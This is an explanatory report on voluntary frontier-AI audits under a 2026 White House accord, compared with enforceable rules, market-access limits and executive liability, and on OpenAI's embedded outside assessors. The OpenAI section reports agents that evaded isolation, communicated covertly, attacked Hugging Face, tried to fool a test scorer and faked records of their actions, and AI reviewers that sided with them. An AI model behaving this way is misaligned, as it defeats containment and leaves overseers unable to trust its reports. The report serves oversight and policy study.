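# Voluntary AI audits and the alternatives: enforceable rules, market-access limits and executive liability

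## What an AI audit is and what would make it oversight

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by someone outside the responsible team. The auditor checks whether claims, controls or conduct meet a stated standard and reports the result in writing. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies build them, and much of the information an outsider would need to judge them is confidential.

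In September 2026 the leaders of six US companies promised at the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They have since agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These audits will be voluntary, meaning that no law requires them and each company will decide who audits it, what the audit covers and what the public learns.

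BBB National Programs is a US nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it does not oppose voluntary arrangements as such. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which lets government and industry exchange information and spot risks, from accountability, which also needs standards, independent evaluation and some way of checking conduct against promises. By that standard, an audit is oversight only if someone outside the company can learn of a problem and get something done about it.

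### Evaluation, audit, certification, supervision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model this way before its public release (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The test produces a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether the measured level is acceptable. Outside testers also don't always act as a check on the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists adding expertise or capacity in busy periods as one use of third parties, which has little to do with verifying claims.

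An audit checks claims or conduct against a standard, and its evidence may include evaluations, internal documents and interviews with staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and to evaluate a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. By that standard, they judged that frontier auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest example they name is a review by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

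A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a fixed set of criteria. An audit can end in a mixed finding that takes some reading; a certificate gives a customer a yes or a no. The closest current example applies to software built on top of frontier models. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, can earn a certificate called AIUC-1, and the American accountants' professional body now pairs it with SOC 2, a long-established examination of a service company's controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the technical testing repeats every quarter. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance.)

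Government supervision means that a public authority monitors a company and has legal power to demand information or action. The United States has no general supervisor for frontier models, but its government has used this kind of power. On 12 June 2026 it took export-control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, which an auditor could not have done. British and American government testers have also found safety issues that developers fixed before release, but such testing counts as supervision only if the authority can require the fixes.

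### What an auditor can examine

The most familiar kind of AI audit examines the model. An auditor can test whether it writes working attack code, gives dangerous help with biology, or lies about what it has done. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests outside the specific settings in which they take place. Evaluators also worry that models notice when they are being tested and change their behavior. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the final model. They compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors follow the whole process because nobody can tell from the end product alone whether it is safe.

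An auditor can also examine a company's controls, including the filters that make a model refuse certain requests, the monitoring meant to catch misuse, and the security meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model may be able to help with a cyberattack, for example, the auditor checks whether the safeguards against that work for every customer, even when someone tries to get around them. Controls also matter inside the company, because a model that only staff use can do damage without ever going through a test of public products.

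Managers' decisions are harder to examine, and outside assessors have so far paid them comparatively little attention. An assessor might ask whether leadership narrowed the safety team's remit to meet a launch date, or who heard a warning and what they did about it. The evidence lies in governance records and in what employees are willing to say. Aviation offers a precedent, since US regulators' assessments there include employees' own view of the safety culture. Brundage and colleagues also take a warning from aviation, citing the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a regime of excessive self-certification. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one of its parts, such as trusting a company because its model passed every test when its managers would have released the model even if it had failed.

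### The dispute over self-chosen audits

Critics argue that a voluntary audit leaves every important decision with the company being audited. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. The results of earlier promises give the critics some support. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found better testing for flaws but no meaningful transparency or accountability, and it was unclear whether the companies would have behaved differently without the commitments. Another worry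 is that a weak audit does more harm than none. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, lists false confidence and "safety washing", the use of safety work as decoration, among the risks.

Defenders answer that law moves slowly and that nobody can write good rules for a practice that barely exists. They add that developers understand their systems best and that their voluntary safety frameworks have already shaped legislation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* traces laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, to those frameworks. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the libertarian case, welcoming companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence as a way to avoid the usual failings of licensing. A commentary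 in Fortune (2026) adds that most safety expertise is now inside the companies, and that independent verification would help it grow elsewhere and give insurers a basis for pricing risk. Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that campaigns for audits, expects insurers and large customers to demand them without any law, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. This has worked for household goods, where manufacturers pay for an independent safety mark because shoppers avoid products without one. The analogy is weaker where the people at risk are not the customers, because a buyer may care much more about whether a model works than about whether a stranger could use it to attack a hospital.

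### Six questions that decide what an audit is worth

Both sides can be right about different audits, because the word covers very different arrangements. Six questions separate them.

1. Who picks and pays the auditor? A company that can replace its auditor can punish a strict one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash: banks paid them to grade packages of loans, and when one agency balked at the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Those agencies had government certification, so a licence alone does not cure the problem. Nor is money the only tie. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms.

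2. Against what standard? Without an agreed one, two companies could keep the same promise through audits of vastly different rigour, as Desai warns, and a reader of the reports could not tell which was which. A fixed standard has its own weakness. Manheim and colleagues observe that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year, so they want a standing board that keeps revising the criteria.

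3. With what access? An auditor can find only what the company lets it reach, in the time it allows. Most evaluators of frontier models get the same access as ordinary users. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, against the 20 or more that a voluntary standard for evaluators describes as often necessary, and it cut back the scope of its assessment.

4. Who sees the findings? A report that stays with management can improve the company but cannot inform a customer, an investor or a legislator. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a model's weaknesses could serve as instructions for exploiting them. The columnist in the Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* would let companies correct errors of fact and ask for dangerous details to come out, while the auditor keeps control of its conclusions and records any disagreement.

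5. What must follow a bad finding? The company might have to repair the fault, submit to a new test or hold back the release. If nothing must follow, it can read the report, disagree and ship the model on schedule.

6. Who can compel it? A promise is worth most when somebody other than its maker can enforce it. One test comes from CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks: any agreement it strikes with a company must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former member of its staff applies that test to AI in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. There may be some compulsion even behind a voluntary promise, since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a company that publicly commits to something and fails to do it. But the Cato Institute,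 which makes that point in the accord's favour, also asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust".

How much each question matters depends on the setting. A nuclear regulator can accept a confidential report because it has the power to shut a plant down. Where no authority has such power, oversight depends more on publication, and a secret finding with no consequences is hard to call oversight, even if the auditor is honest and expert.

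### Three alternatives

Critics of self-chosen audits propose three remedies.

| Remedy | When it acts | Whom it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable rule | The duty runs all the time; the penalty follows a breach | The company, through fines or orders |
| Market-access limit | Before release, or when an authority withdraws a product | The product, and through it the company's revenue and customers |
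| Executive liability | After misconduct, though the fear of it acts earlier | A named manager |

An enforceable rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can compel a company to meet. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A rule can require almost anything, including that a company commission an audit. The usual objections to requiring audits are cost and the lack of settled standards. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, records one business group's estimate that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and another group's reply that this is modest next to the cost of developing the system. The reply seems plainly right for a frontier company, but a small firm might disagree.

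A market-access limit is a rule under which a company may not sell or release a product, or keep it in use, unless it meets set conditions. It is a kind of enforceable rule, but it deserves its own name because the company must show that the product qualifies before releasing it, whereas under an ordinary duty the authority must catch a breach. The United States made approval before sale mandatory for medicines after a toxic drug killed over 100 people in 1937. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, floated vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the legal forum Just Security. Such vetting delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. President Trump pulled a draft order on pre-release review in May over concerns that it could slow American firms racing against China.

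Executive liability means legal consequences that fall on a manager personally, such as a fine, a ban from office or prison. Tsetis (2026), who founded a food supplement company and invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues for it in *Giorgos Tsetis*. Tsetis considers corporate penalties "just another line item" for companies of this size, and notes that an executive who misstates revenue to investors already faces personal consequences. The proposal would not punish every failure, only leaders who knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, deprive their safety teams of resources or ignore them, or hide problems from regulators and the public. The evidence is mostly personal experience. Tsetis writes that in a supplement business, a checklist showed what to test, and personal exposure made its founder worry about what the list left out.

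All of these remedies can be combined with an audit. A legislator can require one, a regulator can make release depend on its result, and a prosecutor can use an ignored finding to show that a manager knew about the problem. The remedies also depend on one another. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable for damage but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, since liability would be "pointless" without suitable rules. That goes a little far, because courts can develop standards of care case by case, though they do so slowly and usually after someone has been harmed.

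## The White House accord of 2026: audits by firms the companies choose

The promise to hire outside auditors goes back to a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the corporate signatories: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and Trump told federal agencies to adopt it the same day. (Researchers use the word more narrowly, for a system that surpasses people at everything.)

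Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In the summer before the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Some of the organisations affected never noticed, according to PYMNTS. According to Nautilus, Amodei called in mid-September for slower development and a law requiring outside audits, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. The accord includes neither measure. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

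### What the companies signed

The signatories describe four layers of controls and audits that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. The text names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
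3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and listed companies have worked this way for a long time. The principle, according to National Law Review, is that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. Under the document, the outside assessor examines the company's controls. The board committee chooses whether to ask if the model itself is too dangerous to release, or if managers would overrule a warning to meet a launch date. Because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could arguably satisfy it with tests that measure how well a filter works without judging whether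 that is good enough.

The accord's verbs are also weak. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the foreign-investment committee CFIUS, negotiated binding security agreements with companies there. He points out in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove such a sentence false. Martin finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

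In the accord's closing sentence, the signatories add that, whether or not a law requires these controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the accord gives almost no detail about what kind of audit they have committed to.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines, but the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. The table follows Stan's account, which lists SpaceX, while reports of the signing list xAI. Musk runs both companies.

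| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with a timeline, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

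This is an improvement on "should", because it will be possible to check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company can meet the January deadline by signing a contract, and the work might then take one month or two years.

The order of the steps is also odd. Companies hire the auditor a month before they need to have any standards for it to check against, and those standards are their own. An auditor who arrives early can warn the company which standards are impossible to test, but it has then helped to write the rules. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it now reviews. The January board meeting has a similar problem, since the directors will probably not have an audit report by then.

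The roadmap is the only one of the three steps due in December that has to be announced. As the list is written, a company could hire an auditor without naming it publicly.

### The six questions, applied

The company picks and pays its own auditor. The accord has no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and no rule about who qualifies. A firm chosen by the company can still do serious work, as National Law Review acknowledges, but how much to trust its report depends on the safeguards around that choice. Desai lists some that other kinds of audit already use but the accord lacks. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships with the company before starting, document how they handle conflicts of interest, and submit their own work to outside review.

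The auditors judge a company's safeguards against the company's own intentions. If a company intends its filter to catch nine in ten requests for help with a biological weapon, and an auditor confirms that it does, the filter is operating as intended. The signatories gave nobody outside the company the job of deciding whether nine in ten is enough. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance cited by Nautilus, says the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. The companies promised to develop standards together, which would presumably be better than six private ones, but the firms being judged would still be writing them.

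The accord has no terms on auditors' access, so each company sets its own. OpenAI's recent terms for outside assessors let the company approve the members of many of the teams and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The board committee sees the audit findings, and the companies have no duty to show them to anyone else. Amodei has argued that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence, according to the Financial Express. The newspaper's columnist is still critical, and compares the companies' position with that of a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish. The comparison will no longer fit Anthropic and OpenAI if they write their public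 positions into their auditors' contracts.

The accord is strongest on what must follow a bad finding, because it makes an internal team responsible for fixing problems and a board committee responsible for seeing that it does. Directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing. Disputed findings are more difficult. Desai imagines an evaluator who reports a serious security hole in a model while the developer contests the result or presses for a narrower scope. The accord does not specify who prevails, or whether the release waits in the meantime. National Law Review similarly points out that the accord does not prescribe how the committee should work or require any response to a serious problem.

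No agency supervises the accord, and breaking it carries no penalty. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce it, under a general law against deceiving consumers.

### The empty-vessel criticism

Most critics of the accord have made some version of the same argument. If a company promises an audit but no standard, scope or consequence is attached, the company can decide what the audit involves. One developer might give a large team months of access to its systems and staff, while another might commission a two-week check of a single filter, and both would have kept the promise.

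When outsiders cannot tell a thorough audit from a weak one, a developer that pays for the thorough one gets no more credit for it and gives its auditor more chances to find something embarrassing. Over time, that developer has reason to buy the cheaper audit. This is a prediction based on incentives, and it is too early to tell whether the six companies will bear it out.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets firms define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. Wheeler similarly objects that the companies settle the scope of their own oversight. Desai says that if major risks fall outside the scope, a buyer who sees a favourable report may take it as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would gain business from a rule requiring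 qualified assessors, which is a reason for caution about that remedy. It is less of a reason to doubt the problems Desai identifies, since National Law Review lists nearly the same gaps: auditor qualifications, independence, methods, reporting and publication.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, has a more basic objection that better drafting would not fix: she thinks companies should not police themselves at all. Her precedent is Meta, which from about 2018 set up bodies and procedures to oversee its own conduct. Khan argues that these seemed intended mainly to keep government away, and jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. The example shows that a company can hide harm while running self-governance schemes. It is weaker evidence that the schemes delayed regulation, because Congress might have done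 nothing anyway. Khan would start with existing laws, including the liability of individual executives, and have Congress add mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her essay is a little unfair in describing Amodei's plan as letting the companies police themselves, because the plan also included compulsory outside audits.

The best reply to the criticism that the accord is an empty vessel is that it has to leave out many details at this stage. National Law Review calls the omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, and suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. This argument is persuasive for testing methods, because a list of required tests written in 2024 would already look dated.

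It does much less to explain the other gaps. New models don't change the questions of whether an auditor may also sell consulting to the company, whether the company may dismiss it for a harsh report, or whether anyone publishes a summary. Desai points out that accountants and security assessors have spent decades on rules for competence and independence. The companies could have adopted some of those rules in a sentence or two.

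### The foreign-investment test

Martin judges the accord by the four-part legal test for CFIUS agreements.

The accord's effectiveness depends mostly on money. Martin thinks it contains promising ideas but does nothing to change the companies' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead. A developer has limited cash, staff and computing power, so making a model's reasoning easier to inspect or cleaning up training data leaves less for improving the model at tasks that customers pay for. Martin argues that moving resources to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. The companies also have little money to spare. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Executives may therefore not slow down even if they sincerely believe they should.

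An audit could make cutting corners a little more expensive if a bad report would frighten large customers. But this again requires someone outside the company to see the report.

When Martin wrote, two days after the signing, the accord was barely verifiable. The December dates have since let outsiders check whether an audit exists, at least if companies name their auditors, but the dates don't affect the audit's quality.

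To be *monitorable*, an agreement needs somebody to keep checking compliance after it is signed. The board committee has that task inside each company. The task force might take it on from outside, but no public body has a duty to. By contrast, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, gave them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reports. As their supervisor, it can go back to a bank whose answer is poor. The accord also has no clause to make it *enforceable*.

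Martin likens the accord to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, and finds the earlier ones more detailed. Seven companies made those commitments at first, and eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Nvidia has also signed the accord, but Palantir has not, although its executives Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar were at the 2026 meeting. A year after the 2023 commitments, it was unclear what they had changed, and it will also be hard to tell what the accord changes. If Anthropic hires an auditor in December, it may well have done so anyway, since its chief executive was asking for compulsory audits before the accord existed.

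### The case for a voluntary accord

The Cato Institute offers the fullest defence of the accord. It argues that rules applied before any harm has happened can catch flaws early, but tend to be too prescriptive and to hold back innovation. Under the accord, an outside specialist looks for flaws in a company's processes before anyone gets hurt, and the company can replace a control that no longer makes sense without waiting for an agency to revise a regulation. Since auditors need no government licence, a new firm with a better method could also enter the field quickly.

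The commentary also argues that if something goes wrong, audits could help the public and the courts tell recklessness or negligence from a true accident or a blind spot in what everyone then regarded as good practice. Critics tend to overlook this argument. The benefit does not depend on publication, because a US court can usually order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit. But a company that expects a jury to read its audit one day has a reason to prefer a narrow scope and mild wording.

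Cato also points out that a new frontier developer that never signed the accord would have no obligation under it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's customary standard of care and hold everyone to it, but that would take years of litigation. Smaller companies are not included in the meetings where the signatories will write standards that may one day apply to them. The commentary adds that the text does not say whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action.

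Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the commercial argument in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders*. Companies want people in the United States and abroad to use their products, but surveys show widespread distrust of AI, so a company that people trust will win more users. Mehta adds that many employees are worried, partly because they work with more advanced models than the public has seen. Mehta once led policy on responsible AI at Google, a signatory, and so probably knows how employees there feel.

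Customers' demand for trust is real, but it rewards good audits only if customers can see the results, or at least know which companies published their reports. In principle this can work without a legal duty, since a company with a good report will want to publish it and buyers will start to wonder about those that don't. This fails if any auditor can certify anything. As Desai says, an executive choosing a supplier needs to know who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. Without a common format, most buyers will see only that six companies have each announced an independent audit.

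Some defenders hope companies will try out the arrangement and Congress will then make whatever works mandatory. The accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", described in National Law Review as possibly its most interesting sentence. Just after the signing, Mehta said no such law was coming in the near future. Copying the four layers into a statute would also not be enough, because legislators would still need to supply everything the companies left out.

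### Can the FTC enforce a promise?

Defenders of the accord answer the charge that nobody can enforce it by pointing to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive trade practices. Mehta explains that a public commitment is a statement of what a company intends, so the agency can treat a failure to follow through as deception. No new legislation would be needed, and Cato's commentary describes this as enough "teeth" to punish bad actors.

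How well this works depends on what the company promised. A company that lets the December deadline pass without hiring an auditor has broken a specific, dated commitment. The FTC could cite that breach, although the company might reply that it meant the promise when it made it. A company that has an auditor review a small part of its systems and then falsely advertises a full independent review has arguably deceived its customers. Critics worry most about a third case, in which a company commissions the same narrow review but describes it accurately and so deceives nobody.

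A law against deception can make a company keep the promises it made in the accord, but it cannot require the company to promise more or apply the accord to companies that did not sign. It may even encourage vagueness, because a lawyer mindful of the FTC will advise promising as little as possible.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information, to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, some of the companies' marketing materials, and what they say about privacy (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). An unnamed source told Axios that the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies.

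This supports the defenders on one important point, because the agency can use existing laws to compel frontier companies to produce evidence, which a voluntary auditor cannot do. The request for marketing materials also fits the deception theory, since investigators would need them to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened.

The FTC's investigation is not evidence that the accord has force. It began in the summer, before anyone had signed, and concerns security incidents and possible harm to consumers. Nobody has yet had the chance to break the December promises. Subpoenas also come at the start of a case, and they don't establish whether the FTC would sue over a missing or weak audit, or whether a court would agree.

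The agency's leadership would have to want to bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House task force and attended the meeting that produced the deadlines, so he knows what the companies promised. But suing a company for a thin audit would mean attacking an arrangement that his own task force negotiated. Engadget describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

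Two commentators who agree on little else both distrust this much discretion. Khan thinks the Trump administration has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests, so the danger is that it will do nothing. Cato's commentary warns that, because nothing limits what the government may do to a company that falls short, officials could impose sanctions with little justification or use export controls to keep a product off the market, as they did with Anthropic's models. A statute that set out the duty and the penalty would ease both worries, which is a problem for an argument based on the advantages of having no statute.

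State officials can bring consumer protection cases too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in October, the day before news of the subpoenas. Khan notes that these laws can also apply when a business injures people by failing to take adequate precautions, regardless of what it promised. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, are therefore as exposed to that kind of case as the six companies that did.

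## OpenAI's embedded assessors: what outside evaluators are allowed to see

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an internal system. Some 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An outsider who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have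 encountered it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had already published as a model for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

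The agreement left out some of METR's other questions, so the investigators did not examine whether the attack belonged to a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, and events before 26 June or after 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The question about a pattern has since become more pressing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

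The investigators originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and on the third visit supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. They write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra days, but the original plan would have produced a noticeably worse report, and readers could not have known it was worse.

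Three people could not read the material in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to side with the agent they were reviewing. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a footnote in the report about an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description. The AI reviewer had failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

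Wijk and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that they could not rule out that their AI reviewers had lied to them. They think their records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The faked passages they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They defend using AI on the grounds that a similar investigation would have been impossible without it in the time they had. This seems right, but it means that the unreliable reading was partly a result of the time limit.

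OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and the investigators changed some structure, emphasis and tone after its comments. In return, they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported that it had not, except in a few marked places. OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

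One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since METR and Redwood's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has to plane crashes, required by law if necessary. The three investigators, whose organisations took no payment, called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable. The faults they disclosed suggest they were not trying to please OpenAI, but they could only investigate the questions it had agreed to.

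METR and Redwood were also taking part in a second, less public exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

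### Altman's promise and the November programme

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access that employees have. Sam Altman publicly promised the same at OpenAI on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access", as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

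The programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the company for a period under agreed terms. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitment under the White House accord, which is much easier to meet than Altman's promise because the accord sets no terms for access.

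| Assessor | Task | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers, with six people for four months | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
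| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for about six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, approved staff | Findings, but none on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards some results. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the chosen run, a freedom the Hugging Face investigators had only in part, but it cannot choose a different run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on what to examine.

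Apollo has the most detailed public terms. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect a model reasoning about it. OpenAI may hold back information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can explain in its reports how redactions affected its conclusions, and will list questions it could not assess.

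Conversations are more restricted. Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The limit on publishing is sensible because employees can be mistaken. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks a manager buried a warning could not discuss it with Apollo until Apollo had notified OpenAI.

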